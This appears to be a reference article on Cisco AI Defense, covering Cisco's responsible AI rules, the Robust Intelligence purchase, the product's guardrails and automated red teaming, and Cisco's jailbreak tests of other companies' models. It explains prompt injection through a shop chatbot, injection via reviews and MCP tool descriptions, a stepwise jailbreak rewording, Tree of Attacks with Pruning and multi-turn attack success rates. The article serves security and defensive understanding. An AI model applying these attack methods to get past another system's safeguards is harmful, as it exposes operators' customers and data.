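# Cisco AI Defense and Cisco's responsible AI governance

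## Before the product: Cisco's AI rules and the purchase of Robust Intelligence, 2018 to 2024

Cisco AI Defense is a commercial security product that finds the AI systems a company uses, tests them for weaknesses and filters what goes in and out of them. Cisco, the American maker of networking equipment, announced it on 15 January 2025, a few months after buying Robust Intelligence, the start-up that developed much of the product's technology.

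An example shows the problem the product addresses. Suppose a furniture shop puts a chatbot on its website and instructs the underlying language model to answer questions about orders and deliveries and never reveal another customer's details. A visitor then tells the bot to disregard those instructions and list yesterday's orders with names and addresses. If the bot lists them, the visitor has carried out a prompt injection, the use of text to make an AI system follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. The attack can work because the model receives the shop's rules and the visitor's message as a single sequence of text, and nothing guarantees that the shop's rules will take priority. An attacker could also place the same text in a product review that the bot reads while looking up an answer, without joining the conversation.

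The shop can add a guardrail, a separate filter that inspects each incoming message and outgoing answer and blocks whatever looks like an attack or a leak. The filter may miss a clever attack, or block a message from a customer who innocently asks the bot to "ignore my last order." The shop can also have someone attack the bot before the public can use it, a practice called red teaming. Human red teams are slow, and an AI application can change every week, so several firms now sell algorithmic red teaming, in which software generates the attacks, sends them and scores the responses.

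### Cisco's rules for its own AI

Cisco's internal rules grew out of a different worry, about how AI might affect the people it is used on. Cisco (2018) wrote in a set of human rights position statements that the unknown effects of AI called for "business commitments to proactively respect human rights". The company listed the rights it thought at risk (non-discrimination, privacy, free expression, children's rights, labour rights) and gave examples such as courts using AI in sentencing or employers using it to shortlist candidates. It made fairly soft commitments to raise awareness among its engineers, support ethics training and take a "human rights by design" approach to new products, which included assessing their risks. The statements did not set up an AI committee or a review that a product could fail.

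Cisco's chief legal officer said in November 2023 that the company had created a dedicated privacy team in 2015 and would not approve a product for launch until that team had completed a privacy impact assessment. Cisco later modeled its AI review on this process.

Cisco usually dates its formal AI rules to 2022, when it published six Responsible AI Principles and a Responsible AI Framework to carry them out, but work on the framework had begun by 2021. Cisco's *Purpose Report 2021* (2021) described a "Responsible AI/ML Framework" with an incident team and an oversight committee, though it put the committee's duties in the future tense. It also stated that every Cisco product using machine learning had to meet a common set of design requirements.

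The principles are transparency, fairness, accountability, privacy, security and reliability. In the 2024 text, Cisco attached a working practice to each:

- **Transparency:** inform users, "as appropriate", when and how its technology employs AI.
- **Fairness:** look for harmful bias in systems directly involved in "consequential decisions", those with a possible legal or human rights impact on someone.
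- **Accountability:** document uses, assess their impact and have a group of leaders from several functions oversee them.
- **Privacy:** build controls on personal data into the product.
- **Security:** apply secure-development methods to AI, including threat modelling and monitoring.
- **Reliability:** check that a system keeps to its purpose under varying conditions.

The furniture shop's chatbot problem falls mainly under security, and partly under privacy and reliability. A filter against prompt injection does not address fairness or transparency. The example Cisco chose to showcase its framework was a fairness problem that involved no attack. Cisco (2022) reported that early research versions of the virtual backgrounds in Webex, its video-meeting service, handled certain hair textures and styles badly and sometimes cut out part of a person's appearance. The engineers gathered more varied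 training data and fixed the fault before release.

The framework has five parts. Guidance and oversight is the job of the Responsible AI Committee. Controls are requirements added to Cisco's Secure Development Lifecycle, its standard process for building software; Cisco (2022) called them "lightweight" in an August post. Incident management extends the company's existing system for security and privacy breaches to complaints about AI, and requires Cisco to report findings to the person who complained or to a wider group. Industry leadership covers Cisco's participation in standards bodies and industry forums. External engagement covers work with governments and research institutions, as well as lobbying; in the 2024 version, Cisco undertakes to "monitor, track, and influence" AI legislation. The last two parts concern Cisco's dealings with outside groups and do little to constrain any particular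 product.

The committee consists of senior executives from engineering, sales, privacy, security, human rights, legal, government affairs, human resources and other functions. It advises the company, oversees adoption of the framework, and reviews both sensitive or high-risk uses of AI proposed by business units and incident reports for bias or discrimination. The framework lists members' functions but not their names, and it provides no seat for anyone from outside Cisco. This is ordinary for a corporate committee, but it means that Cisco's own employees review the risky products Cisco wants to sell.

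#### When Cisco requires an assessment

Cisco's main check on an individual system is the AI Impact Assessment. Trained assessors collect information on the model, its training data, any fine-tuning (further training for a particular job), the prompts, privacy practices and testing methods, and consider both intended and unintended uses. Cisco has changed which systems must be assessed, and the version of its framework with a 2022 copyright line differs from the 2024 version in several places.

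| | 2022 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| What Cisco assesses | Only AI with a direct part in decisions that might harm someone's legal position or human rights | "Relevant AI use cases, models, and functions" |
| Risks in view | Legal and human rights impact | Risks including those to privacy, security and human rights |
| Incidents covered | Bias and discrimination | Reported AI incidents in general |
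| Who handles incidents | Responsible AI Incident Response Team | AI Governance Team |
| Specific controls listed | Bias mitigation, model monitoring, fairness, transparency | No such list |

The 2024 wording widened the scope on paper. If Cisco had built the furniture shop's chatbot in 2022, it could well have escaped assessment, because it makes no decisions with legal consequences for anyone. Under the 2024 wording, the chatbot would probably need an assessment, provided that somebody at Cisco counted it as "relevant", a word the framework leaves undefined. The old test was narrow, but an outsider could at least have argued about whether a product met it. The 2024 version also dropped the list of specific controls, although Cisco's *Responsible AI* page still carried that list, in nearly the 2022 wording, in August 2026.

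The change in practice probably came before the 2024 document. In the November 2023 post, the chief legal officer wrote that Cisco does an assessment when its engineers develop a product or feature powered by AI, and when it engages an outside vendor to supply AI for its own operations. Neither condition depends on consequential decisions. In a later post on the EU AI Pact, a set of voluntary pledges to start implementing the EU's AI law before most of its duties applied, Cisco said it built the assessment process in 2023 because of the spread of generative AI. That account can't be complete, because the company was already writing about "Responsible AI Impact Assessments" in December 2022. Perhaps it ran a smaller version first. Cisco made the broadest and most recent of these statements in its *FY25 Purpose Report* (2025), where it wrote that it performs an assessment before it "provides,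 integrates, or deploys AI", without the qualifier "relevant".

All of this is Cisco's own account, and the company could broaden its promises without reviewing its systems thoroughly. In the 2023 post, Cisco says a product can't launch without a privacy assessment, but it doesn't say the same about the AI assessment. Its principles do include additional measures for risky cases. An earlier Cisco text provided for extra integrity controls where a system might affect safety. The 2024 text adds further validation and testing, and extends the treatment to other higher-risk uses. Neither version of the framework reports how many systems Cisco has assessed or whether it has ever held one back.

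### Robust Intelligence

The technology came from Robust Intelligence, which Yaron Singer, a Harvard professor of computer science and applied mathematics, founded in 2019 with Kojin Oshiba, according to Harvard Magazine's *Understanding AI Vulnerabilities*. Sequoia Capital's *A Robust Safeguard for Generative AI*, an investor's profile of the company, says the two met when Oshiba, then an undergraduate, attended Singer's graduate seminar. CTech's *Cisco to acquire Yaron Singer's Robust Intelligence to enhance AI security* gives 2021 as the founding year, but this looks like a mistake, because SecurityWeek's *Cisco to Acquire AI Security Firm Robust Intelligence* traces the start-up's funding rounds back to 2019. When the company came out of stealth, it had 15 staff, 10 clients and $14 million from a group led by Sequoia, according to Global Venturing's *Robust Intelligence grasps $14m*.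 It raised another $30 million in December 2021, bringing the total to $44 million.

Robust Intelligence's best-known product was the AI Firewall. An ordinary firewall inspects network traffic and blocks what breaks its rules. The AI Firewall sat around a model and, according to CX Today's *Cisco to Acquire Robust Intelligence, the AI-Focused Security Startup*, evaluated everything that went in and came out. It was a guardrail in the sense of the chatbot example. Before ChatGPT, though, the company's customers mostly worried about models making bad predictions from bad data, a concern reflected in the title of an early company page, *We instill integrity in AI-based decision making*. CTech judged the product somewhat ahead of its time and reported that demand surged once chatbots had made AI's mistakes visible to everybody.

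The second strand was testing. NVIDIA's *Robust Intelligence CEO Yaron Singer on the AI Podcast* described a system that constantly stress-tested the models it protected, and Cisco's page about the acquired company credits Robust Intelligence with pioneering algorithmic red teaming. One research project listed there used AI to find prompts that broke the safety training of large language models, including GPT-4 and Llama-2, within minutes. Another found that fine-tuning a model can damage its safety training. The second result matters more for an ordinary business, which may fine-tune a model with sound safety training on its own documents and end up with one that is easier to abuse. The original developer's tests no longer cover that model, so someone has to test it again. This is a good argument for automated testing, and it also helps companies sell such testing.

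#### The purchase and its dates

Cisco's investment arm had put money into Robust Intelligence about two years before the purchase, according to CX Today. Cisco announced the deal in *Fortifying the Future of Security for AI* (2024), stressing that it could insert the start-up's protections into networking and security products that already carry customers' traffic. It also said the purchase reinforced its "dedication to responsible AI".

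Cisco announced its intent to buy Robust Intelligence on 26 August 2024, according to its list of acquisitions, and completed the purchase in September. It reported the completion in a note dated 24 September 2024, which it added to the announcement post. Other sources date the purchase differently. Harvard Magazine gives August 2024, the month of the announcement, and a job advertisement, Cisco's *AI Researcher*, gives "fall 2024". Cisco's page about Robust Intelligence gives October 2024, which matches neither event. The note is more reliable than this later product page because Cisco wrote it at the time.

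Cisco did not disclose the price. A CTech headline dated 22 September 2024, listed on the outlet's *Robust Intelligence* index page, put it at $400 million. That figure is not implausible, since CTech had put the start-up's last valuation at over $200 million, but it comes from only one outlet.

### Who built AI Defense?

Cisco launched AI Defense less than four months after completing the purchase, which is very little time to build a large security product. Two accounts of how Cisco did this appeared at the launch, and both rely on Jeetu Patel, Cisco's chief product officer. In CRN Asia's *Cisco amplifies AI Security with AI Defense*, Patel said that Cisco had designed the product using the "core secret sauce" it acquired with Robust Intelligence. Techzine's *Cisco AI Defense enables secure deployment of AI*, which draws on an interview with Patel, reports that Cisco built the product "from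 the ground up" in about nine months and integrated the acquisition into it.

If Techzine's figure of nine months is right, counting back from mid-January 2025 means Cisco began work in mid-April 2024, about four months before it announced the deal and five before it owned the company. Counting back from March 2025, when customers were due to get the product, gives a start in June 2024, still before the announcement. So Cisco very likely had a project under way before Robust Intelligence joined, and Techzine's account can be true in that sense. As an investor, Cisco may also have planned around the start-up's technology from the beginning, but the dates cannot show that.

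They do not show who contributed what, either, but other evidence supports CRN Asia's version. Cisco calls Robust Intelligence "foundational" to the development of AI Defense, and wrote in the job advertisement that the team had joined "to lead security and AI at Cisco". Two of the product's three launch components, automated testing and the runtime filter, also match what the start-up was already selling. Most likely, Cisco had started on the surrounding platform, with its links to the company's other security products, and Robust Intelligence supplied most of the methods for testing and filtering AI. "From the ground up" is a fair description of the platform but a misleading one of the testing and filtering methods.

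## The January 2025 launch: how the product worked and how the press received it

Cisco (2025) began its public case for AI Defense, in the launch release of 15 January 2025, by reporting that only 29% of survey respondents felt fully equipped to detect and prevent unauthorized tampering with AI. The figure comes from the company's 2024 AI Readiness Index. According to Cisco (2024), an independent research firm surveyed 7,985 senior business leaders in 30 markets for the index, all at organizations with at least 500 employees. The figure measures respondents' confidence, so it doesn't show whether anyone had tampered with their AI systems. The other 71% presumably includes managers who felt fairly well equipped.

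Cisco also wrote that AI is hard to secure because a weakness can be in the model or in the application around it, and because developers, users and vendors each hold part of the responsibility. Jeetu Patel added at the launch event that AI has no central database of vulnerabilities, according to TechTarget's *Cisco AI cybersecurity launch touts shadow AI defense*. A security team can look up the known flaws in its version of an ordinary program, but it more or less has to attack a language model that its own developers have fine-tuned to find the flaws in it.

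### Two jobs and four components

Cisco gave the product two jobs. One is to secure the AI applications a company builds, such as the furniture shop's chatbot. The other is to control how employees use outside tools such as ChatGPT, including tools that nobody has approved, which the industry calls shadow AI. In a launch post, Cisco named four components:

| Component | Job | What it does |
|---|---|---|
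| AI Access | Employees' use of outside tools | Lists the AI tools in use, rates their risk, and limits access and data sharing |
| AI Cloud Visibility | The company's own applications | Lists the models and AI applications in the company's clouds, approved or not |
| AI Model and Application Validation | The company's own applications | Attacks a model automatically, reports its weaknesses and recommends guardrails |
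| AI Runtime Protection | The company's own applications | Filters prompts and responses during use |

Patel counted only three components when he spoke to Techzine, apparently because he treated the two kinds of discovery as one.

### One chatbot, from discovery to live filtering

Suppose the hypothetical furniture shop buys AI Defense. The steps below follow a white paper (Cisco, 2025) whose main example is a similar customer-service application.

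The shop's developers have trained a model on old support conversations and put it in the company's cloud account without telling the security team. AI Defense looks for models like this in cloud logs and in records of the Domain Name System, which computers consult before connecting to a named service. The model appears on the security team's list, and the team orders a scan.

The validation service now writes hostile prompts and sends them to the model. DJ Sampath, the Cisco vice president who presented the product, illustrated the idea in his conference slides, *Security for AI*. The attacker first asks how to hot-wire a car, which a well-trained model should refuse to answer. The attacker then tells the model to pretend to be a rogue AI, or claims that the question is for a research paper. Finally, the attacker drops the suspicious word and asks how to start an ignition with a spliced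 wire. Cisco searches through such variations using Tree of Attacks with Pruning, a technique from Robust Intelligence. One language model writes several variants of an attack, and the software discards those that stray from the goal and sends the rest to the target. The variants that came closest to working become the starting point for the next round.

Cisco's "security models" then evaluate the replies. These are language models and smaller classifiers that Cisco maintains to detect bad inputs and outputs, and the same set later filters the live traffic. Using the same models for both is economical, but if they can't detect a certain kind of leak, the shop's bot could pass the test and the filter could then let the leak through.

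The shop gets a report. In Sampath's sample, a model passes 153 checks and raises alerts on 55, for a score of 74%. The presenter then applies the recommended guardrails, and the model passes all 208 checks. The jump in this demonstration is less impressive than it looks, because the software had picked guardrails to fit the weaknesses it had just found, and an attacker may well try something the checks didn't cover.

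If the scan shows that the bot sometimes recites supplier prices from the old conversations, the developers could retrain the model. In Cisco's white paper, they decide that refining and retesting would cost too much, so the security team installs a policy that detects and removes the proprietary details. Sampath described this to TechTarget as patching the model with guardrails. The prices remain in the model, so the shop depends on the filter to keep them out of the bot's answers.

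Once the bot is public, an interceptor in the shop's cloud network diverts each message to the model, and each reply from it, to the security models that the shop's policy specifies. If a visitor asks for yesterday's orders, the filter should block the message, and if it misses the message, it can still block the reply. The policy affects speed as well as safety, because the security models differ in how much delay they add and how accurate they are. Where Cisco can't intercept the network traffic, the application can send its messages to AI Defense through a programming interface.

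This second check has a limit that Cisco's example doesn't show. A reply containing a name and address is appropriate when a customer asks about her own delivery but a serious leak when it goes to a stranger, and a filter that reads only the text can't tell the difference. The shop still needs ordinary access controls to stop the bot from fetching other people's orders.

The validation service repeats its tests when developers change the model or when Cisco learns of new attacks. Developers can also add policies between tests. In the white paper's example, developers find that their training data contains unflattering remarks about other vendors, but management is unlikely to approve retraining for several months. The developers add a policy that removes any discussion of those vendors. Cisco says this eliminates the risk only "temporarily."

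A second interceptor sits at the edge of the company's network and checks employees' traffic to and from outside AI tools with the same security models. Cisco's white paper mentions workers at an electronics manufacturer who leaked proprietary source code by asking an AI tool to debug it. A filter on outgoing prompts could plausibly have stopped that leak.

### Why Cisco put the filter outside the model

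Cisco argued that companies shouldn't rely only on the limits that developers build into their models, because companies use several models with different limits, and fine-tuning can weaken them. A separate layer applies one set of rules to every model and stays in place when a company switches models. Chirag Mehta, an analyst at Constellation Research who had doubts about other parts of the launch, agreed with this argument. He told TechTarget that model providers don't know a customer's business or understand its security policies.

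Cisco's second argument was that the network is the right place for the layer, a point it had stressed when it bought Robust Intelligence. Developers then don't have to rewrite each application. Employees' traffic passes through Secure Access, the Cisco cloud service that connects staff to the internet and to company systems. For applications, Cisco planned to use Multicloud Defense, which protects traffic in public clouds, and Hypershield, which puts security checks into servers and switches. In SiliconANGLE's *Unpacking Cisco AI Defense* (2025), Zeus Kerravala, principal analyst at ZK Research, recounted Patel saying that AI Defense and these three products made "1+1+1+1=20". Patel's claim was partly a forecast, because TechTarget listed the Hypershield connection among the features still to come. At launch, AI Defense ran only as a cloud service.

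Cisco's threat-intelligence group, Talos, supplies data on new attacks, which Cisco uses to update the filters. Splunk, the log-analysis company that Cisco had recently bought, receives the alerts and adds context from other systems, so an analyst might see the shop's blocked prompt next to a suspicious login from the same user. In its launch post, Cisco also credited detection models "powered by Scale AI", an outside company, but Techzine reported that Cisco had created and trained the security models itself.

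The most technical objection of the launch came from Dev Nag, chief executive of the chatbot company QueryPal, who disputed the network argument. He said in TechNewsWorld's *Cisco Announces 'Radical' Approach to AI Security* that many attacks happen in the application or the model, where network monitoring alone can't detect them. He also expected gaps in the protection of training systems and downloaded models. His first point is only partly fair, since Cisco's interceptors send prompts and replies to models that inspect the content. The second is stronger, because someone may have tampered with a model months before the filter sees its first reply. GIXtools' *Cisco offers AI application visibility, access control, threat defense*, a repost of a Network World article, described a partial remedy in which Cisco automatically scans open-source models and files for malicious code. But a Cisco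 slide deck from later in 2025 still labeled supply-chain scanning as a beta feature.

Krista Case, an analyst at The Futurum Group, told TechTarget that a determined employee could get around the employee controls by using an unapproved AI tool on a personal device without Cisco's software, though AI Defense might still keep that person away from highly sensitive company data.

Cisco's launch post promised "unmatched protection", but its own researchers were more cautious about the limits of such products in September 2025. In *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks*, they wrote that no known approach can prevent novel attacks on language models. They compared AI protection to malware protection, which lowers risk but does not guarantee immunity.

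### How much time does automated testing save?

At the launch, Patel said most companies take seven to 10 weeks to validate a model, but "We can do it within 30 seconds." Cisco's own report on the event also contrasted weeks with seconds (Cisco, 2025). Later that year, the company's slide deck *Cisco AI Defense* (Schwartz, 2025) gave a longer estimate of 7 to 15 weeks for manually red teaming one model, and divided the work into ten steps.

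The comparison looks rather generous to Cisco because Patel was setting the length of a whole project against the running time of a program. Of the listed steps, running the individual tests takes one to two weeks. The rest of the time goes to work such as setting up computers, writing test code, comparing models, compiling a report and even fine-tuning or retraining the model. The estimates add up to about 7 to 15 weeks only if no two steps overlap. After the program ran, the shop's staff would still have to read the report, decide which alerts matter and choose their policies.

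Automation probably saves a lot of time, especially for a company that retests after every change, but it doesn't remove the need for people. Karen Walsh, who runs the cybersecurity consultancy Allegro Solutions, told TechNewsWorld that many organizations need human testers who understand how to coax sensitive information out of a model. She hoped Cisco's product would at least catch the baseline problems so those testers could focus on more sophisticated attacks.

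### Why false alarms matter

A fast filter is of little use if it is often wrong. Because hostile messages are rare, even a small error rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. As a hypothetical example, not a measurement of AI Defense, suppose the furniture shop's bot receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 0.1% are hostile. The filter catches 95% of the hostile prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

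| | Prompts | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 9,990 | 989,010 |

The filter raises 10,940 alarms, of which 950, or about 9%, are real. Better detection would hardly change this, because a filter that caught all 1,000 attacks would still raise about ten false alarms for every real one. Cutting the rate of wrongful flags from 1% to 0.1% would bring the share of real alarms to almost half.

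The effect of the errors depends on how the shop uses the filter. If it blocks everything the filter flags, 9,990 harmless messages go unanswered, and some of those customers will phone instead or shop elsewhere. If it sends the flagged messages to an analyst, the analyst will read many false alarms and may start to ignore them. A buyer would therefore want to know the filter's rate of wrongful flags as well as its detection rate. Cisco gave neither rate in the launch release or the March white paper. The white paper describes security models that block "only a tiny fraction" of the information an AI tool retrieves, but as part of an illustrative scenario.

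### Reception

Mehta asked for these numbers in January. "What are the false positives? What are the false negatives?" he told TechTarget, adding that Cisco would have to prove the product worked. He noted that Robust Intelligence's technology was very new and that nobody had yet seen how easy it was to deploy or run. This was the most useful criticism of the launch because Cisco could have answered it with data.

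Much of the other coverage repeated Cisco's claims. CRN quoted Patel at length but no outside expert, and printed his claim that no other company was doing what Cisco did. SiliconANGLE's *New Cisco AI Defense solution safeguards AI applications and data* (2025), a news item separate from Kerravala's analysis, reused much of the press release's wording. The Network World article relied on Tom Gillis, a Cisco senior vice president, who said the product "uses AI to protect AI". Pfister's *AI Defense*, published by the German outlet heise, also mostly restated Cisco's claims, but gave the release month as February, where Cisco had given March.

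Cisco's description of AI Defense as "radical" reached a news headline by way of a newsletter piece made in partnership with the company. The Rundown AI's *Cisco launches AI Defense*, a question-and-answer session with Patel, openly disclosed the partnership. In it, Patel called the product "a radical approach". TechNewsWorld then put "Radical" in its headline and described the session as an exclusive interview, without mentioning the partnership. To its credit, TechNewsWorld also sought out independent critics, but one of its favorable quotes, from an executive at the technology services company World Wide Technology, came directly from Cisco's release.

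Analysts were mostly favorable. In Dark Reading's *Cisco Previews AI Defenses to Cloud Security Platform*, Jeffrey Schwartz reported that analysts believed Cisco was the first major company to automate model testing on this scale. Frank Dickson of the research firm IDC said he knew of nobody who had done anything close and that a 30-second test "looks pretty slick". Scott Crawford of 451 Research, quoted in the same article, made the narrower claim that Cisco was the first large vendor to buy a start-up of this kind. TechTarget noted that other recently announced products could already detect and block malicious prompts, so any lead Cisco had was in testing.

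Case (2025), in *Cisco AI Defense*, judged the network approach "sound" because Cisco had already installed so much network equipment. NAND Research's *Research Note* said the approach set Cisco apart from its rivals, but expected more competition and described execution and integration as critical. NAND Research and Futurum both disclose that they work for technology companies, and Futurum's disclosure covers those named in Case's article. Aragon Research's *Cisco Tackles AI Security with New AI Defense App* recommended that companies seriously consider the product and predicted that it would become another line item for security chiefs to buy. That prediction is somewhat at odds with Patel's promise that customers wouldn't need another standalone product, although an integrated product can still be charged for separately.

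None of these analysts reported testing AI Defense. Kerravala called the vision impressive but wrote that the proof would come when the product was available. He also reported that at three events for IT executives that week, with about 50 people in all, he had found that security was the main thing holding most of them back from AI. This supports Cisco's account of the problem but isn't evidence that AI Defense works.

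Techzine called the launch a big and necessary step, and noted that many organizations accept some lock-in but don't want to rely completely on a single supplier. Patel replied that the platform was open and that customers could run it alongside other companies' security products. This doesn't fully resolve the concern, because the common layer is most valuable when every AI application passes through it, which is also when it is hardest to replace.

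Nag's harshest remark was that AI Defense appeared to be primarily a repackaging of existing security products with some AI monitoring added. This seems wrong about the testing service, since Cisco had only just acquired that technology, as Nag acknowledged. His criticism is more plausible for AI Access. Case wrote that Secure Access customers had nothing new to install, and Andrew Schwartz, in later slides, listed employees' use of outside tools under Secure Access and only the applications that companies build themselves under AI Defense.

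Patel was more cautious when addressing the firms that would resell the product. He told Channel Futures that Cisco would spend the first few months learning, because it still had to see how organizations would use AI Defense (*Cisco Unleashes AI Defense For Enterprises*).

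## From chatbots to agents: the product's growth and the evidence for it, 2025 to 2026

Cisco spent much of 2025 and 2026 adapting AI Defense to AI agents, which take actions through software tools as well as producing text. Suppose the furniture shop lets its chatbot change account details, issue refunds and send emails. The message "Your refund is on its way" is harmless as text, but the agent may have sent several hundred dollars to a stranger. To issue a refund, the agent makes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies details such as an order number and an amount. The filter therefore has to check the tool call before the tool acts on it.

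Checking each call separately still leaves a gap. An agent might change the email address on an account, fetch the latest invoice and send it to the address on file. Each step is routine for the shop's staff, but together they could send a customer's details to whoever asked for the change. In October 2026, Cisco released Project Quarry to address this problem. *Cisco Open Sources Quarry to Catch AI Agent Attacks* (Townsend, 2026) describes it as an open-source rule language for detecting attacks that emerge only across a sequence of benign actions. In a May data sheet for AI Defense, Cisco (2026) had already promised to block "harmful action chains", so it probably didn't consider the problem solved when it released Quarry.

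Agents also depend on other people's software. Many agents get their tools through MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools or data using a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. The shop might install a courier company's server so that its bot can track parcels. The server's tool descriptions then become part of the text the model receives, so anyone who tampers with them can attempt a prompt injection.

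### What Cisco added

The first major addition was a set of supply chain controls, which cover the models and data a company obtains from others. Cisco (2025) announced them on 28 April 2025, about three months after the launch. They block malicious model files before these enter the company, detect models with risky or restrictive licenses, and enforce bans on suppliers. Blocking malicious files partly answered Dev Nag's objection that a network filter doesn't protect downloaded models. The scanning was still in beta later that year.

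Cisco's release of 10 February 2026 focused more on agents (Cisco, 2026). It was AI Defense's biggest expansion since launch, according to *Cisco Redefines Security for the Agentic Era with AI Defense Expansion*, as reprinted in CIO Influence. An AI BOM, or bill of materials, lists a company's AI software and the outside components it relies on. An MCP Catalog lists the company's MCP servers and helps manage their risks. Cisco also extended its red teaming to multi-turn conversations and more languages, and added guardrails that monitor agents' interactions for poisoned tools or attempts to trigger unauthorized actions.

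Chirag Mehta, the analyst who had asked for Cisco's false-positive and false-negative rates in January 2025, praised the product's coverage in this release, saying it was "targeting the full risk path" from the supply chain to running agents. His quote does not include the error rates he had asked for.

In March, Cisco introduced a self-service Explorer Edition that developers can use to red team their own models and applications. It also announced a software kit for protecting agents at runtime.

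The MCP protections work in two stages. In the shop's case, AI Defense first scans the courier server and its tools for weaknesses and gives them a risk score. The shop sets a policy that allows low-risk tools and blocks the others. Once the agent is running, AI Defense enforces that policy and inspects both the requests to each permitted tool and the responses, because a parcel record could also contain a prompt injection.

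A list of approved tools can't catch every improper action. An agent may send a well-formed request to a legitimate refund tool when the customer is owed nothing. The shop would be wise to limit refunds in the payment system itself, where the limit applies regardless of the agent's or the filter's output.

### The product in May 2026

By May 2026, supply chain scanning had taken the place of AI Access among the four components. Cisco now leaves employees' use of outside AI tools to Secure Access and sells AI Defense in three editions:

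| Component | Validation Essentials | Runtime Essentials | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cloud Visibility | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI Model and Application Validation | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI Runtime Protection | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI Supply Chain Risk Management | No | No | Yes |

A customer who uses Runtime Essentials to protect agents can filter MCP traffic but doesn't get the scanning that produces risk scores for MCP servers. The customer would presumably need another way to decide which tools to block.

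Cisco advertises more than 200 attack techniques and threat subcategories in its automated tests. It lists at least 45 prompt injection techniques, 30 data privacy categories, 20 security targets and 50 safety categories. Those minimums total 145, so the list doesn't fully account for the advertised figure. That figure also mixes attack methods with types of harm, and a buyer can't use it to compare AI Defense with a rival that counts differently.

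At launch, AI Defense ran only as a cloud service. Customers can now also run it in a virtual private cloud, a closed-off part of a public cloud, or on their own premises in an AI POD, Cisco's packaged computing system for AI. Cisco says that in both of these deployments, application, model and agent data stay entirely in the customer's environment, and that it receives only the metadata it needs to manage the service. This promise doesn't automatically extend to the hosted service. Keeping the data in its own environment could decide the purchase for a bank or hospital, because the filter has to inspect prompts that contain private information.

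### Policy Studio: writing a guardrail in plain language

Ready-made guardrails cover risks that most companies share, but many companies also have their own rules. Cisco introduced Policy Studio for these rules at its Las Vegas conference in mid-2026.

Cisco explained the tool with the example of a bank's assistant, which should be able to explain how a 401(k), an American retirement account, works but may not be allowed to tell a customer whether to move savings into index funds. A compliance officer describes the rule in ordinary language and can upload policy documents. The tool's AI assistant drafts the policy and then looks for problems in two ways.

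First, the assistant checks the draft policy's wording for gaps. For example, the draft may prohibit recommendations without making clear whether "if you were investing in bonds today" counts as one. Second, it runs the draft on the bank's conversations and groups similar decisions. In Cisco's illustration, one group contains 31 cases in which the draft allowed implicit advice, such as a comparison of past returns that steered the customer toward an investment. The officer answers once for the whole group, and the assistant rewrites the policy. Cisco argues that the officer's work grows with the number of distinct judgments in the policy rather than the number of conversations.

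A language model applies the resulting document to each case while the bank's assistant is in use. One advantage over a hidden classifier is that lawyers and auditors can read the same rules that the filter enforces, though the model may still misapply them. Cisco reports that a reasonably sized open-source model interprets such documents almost as accurately as the leading closed models, but this comparison doesn't show how often either kind of model is wrong. To find out, the bank would need to test the finished policy on conversations that weren't used to draft it.

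### Standard and adaptive red teaming

Policy Studio arrived with adaptive red teaming, which looks for weaknesses specific to one application. Chang and Varakantam (2026), in *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic’s Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming*, distinguish it from standard red teaming, which covers problems that could affect almost any AI system. Standard red teaming is the automated testing that Cisco has offered since launch, and its reports now follow Cisco's own classification of AI threats as well as several outside standards.

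Adaptive red teaming starts from the customer's particular concern:

1. The customer describes in plain language what the test should try to make the agent do.
2. The software examines the target and plans an attack with several stages.
3. It carries out the attack, using the target's responses to refine its approach or change tactics.
4. It assesses the results and reports what it found, with recommended follow-up.
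5. The customer can use Policy Studio to build a guardrail against the weakness.

Cisco gave the example of a financial institution worried that its agent might recommend stocks. A simulated attacker got trading advice from the agent in two turns, and the institution then wrote a policy against such advice. A standard test could easily miss this compliance problem because stock tips are harmless in many other applications.

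The difference is slightly smaller than the names imply. Tree of Attacks with Pruning, the technique Cisco had used since launch, already chose its next attempts based on the target's responses. The newer system's main advance is that it works toward the customer's own goal and examines the target before it plans.

#### The addition of Claude Mythos

On 9 November 2026, Cisco announced that it would add Claude Mythos, an advanced model from the AI company Anthropic, to the adaptive system. Mythos will help plan tests and turn attack ideas into inputs sent to the target. A more capable model should find weaknesses that a weaker one misses, but it would also be useful to criminals, so Cisco set limits on its use. Customers may test only targets they are authorized to test. Each engagement has a named operator and full audit records. Customers choose the target and the objective but get no open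 interface to Mythos.

*Cisco Puts Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Behind AI Defense Red Teaming* (Narcisi, 2026), an article in the trade publication CRN, reported that Cisco runs Mythos in a sandbox, an isolated environment that controls what the model can reach and how it starts subordinate agents. The service was "coming soon" for select enterprises, with wider availability planned for qualified customers and no firm dates, although DJ Sampath, now a senior vice president, spoke as though it already existed: "We give access to Mythos via Cisco AI Defense". Sampath also called it a "game changer" for the firms that resell Cisco's products, but the article gives no figures for how many more weaknesses the system finds with Mythos than without it.

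CRN reported that AI Defense had gained approximately 400 to 500 customers since its launch. That figure does not show how many of them use its guardrails to protect a live application, or how well the guardrails work.

### Cisco's tests of other companies' models

Cisco's most visible evidence comes from tests in which its researchers attacked other companies' models. The first to attract wide attention was in January 2025, when researchers from the former Robust Intelligence and the University of Pennsylvania tested DeepSeek R1, a new Chinese reasoning model. They ran an automated attack with each of 50 random prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Cisco reported that all 50 attacks succeeded, for less than $50 in total, and that the method was similar to the one in AI Defense.

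SecurityWeek reported that the attacks succeeded 26% of the time against OpenAI's o1 and between 36% and 96% of the time against the other models, so DeepSeek R1's 100% was less exceptional than it appeared. With 50 prompts, 96% is 48 successes, only two fewer than against R1. The test is evidence that R1 was easy to attack, but not that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised" its safety, as Cisco suggested. The researchers compared finished models that differed in many ways, and didn't vary the training.

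A larger study, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), followed in November 2025. It used AI Defense's validation service to test eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The researchers sent each model 1,024 single prompts and also attacked it through longer conversations, in which a second model played the attacker and could adjust to the replies. A language model also judged whether each attack had succeeded, and the researchers warned that its verdicts may include both false positives and false negatives.

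| Model | Success with single prompts | Success in conversations | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 21.97% | 92.78% | 4.2 times |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 16.70% | 87.02% | 5.2 times |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% | 6.8 times |
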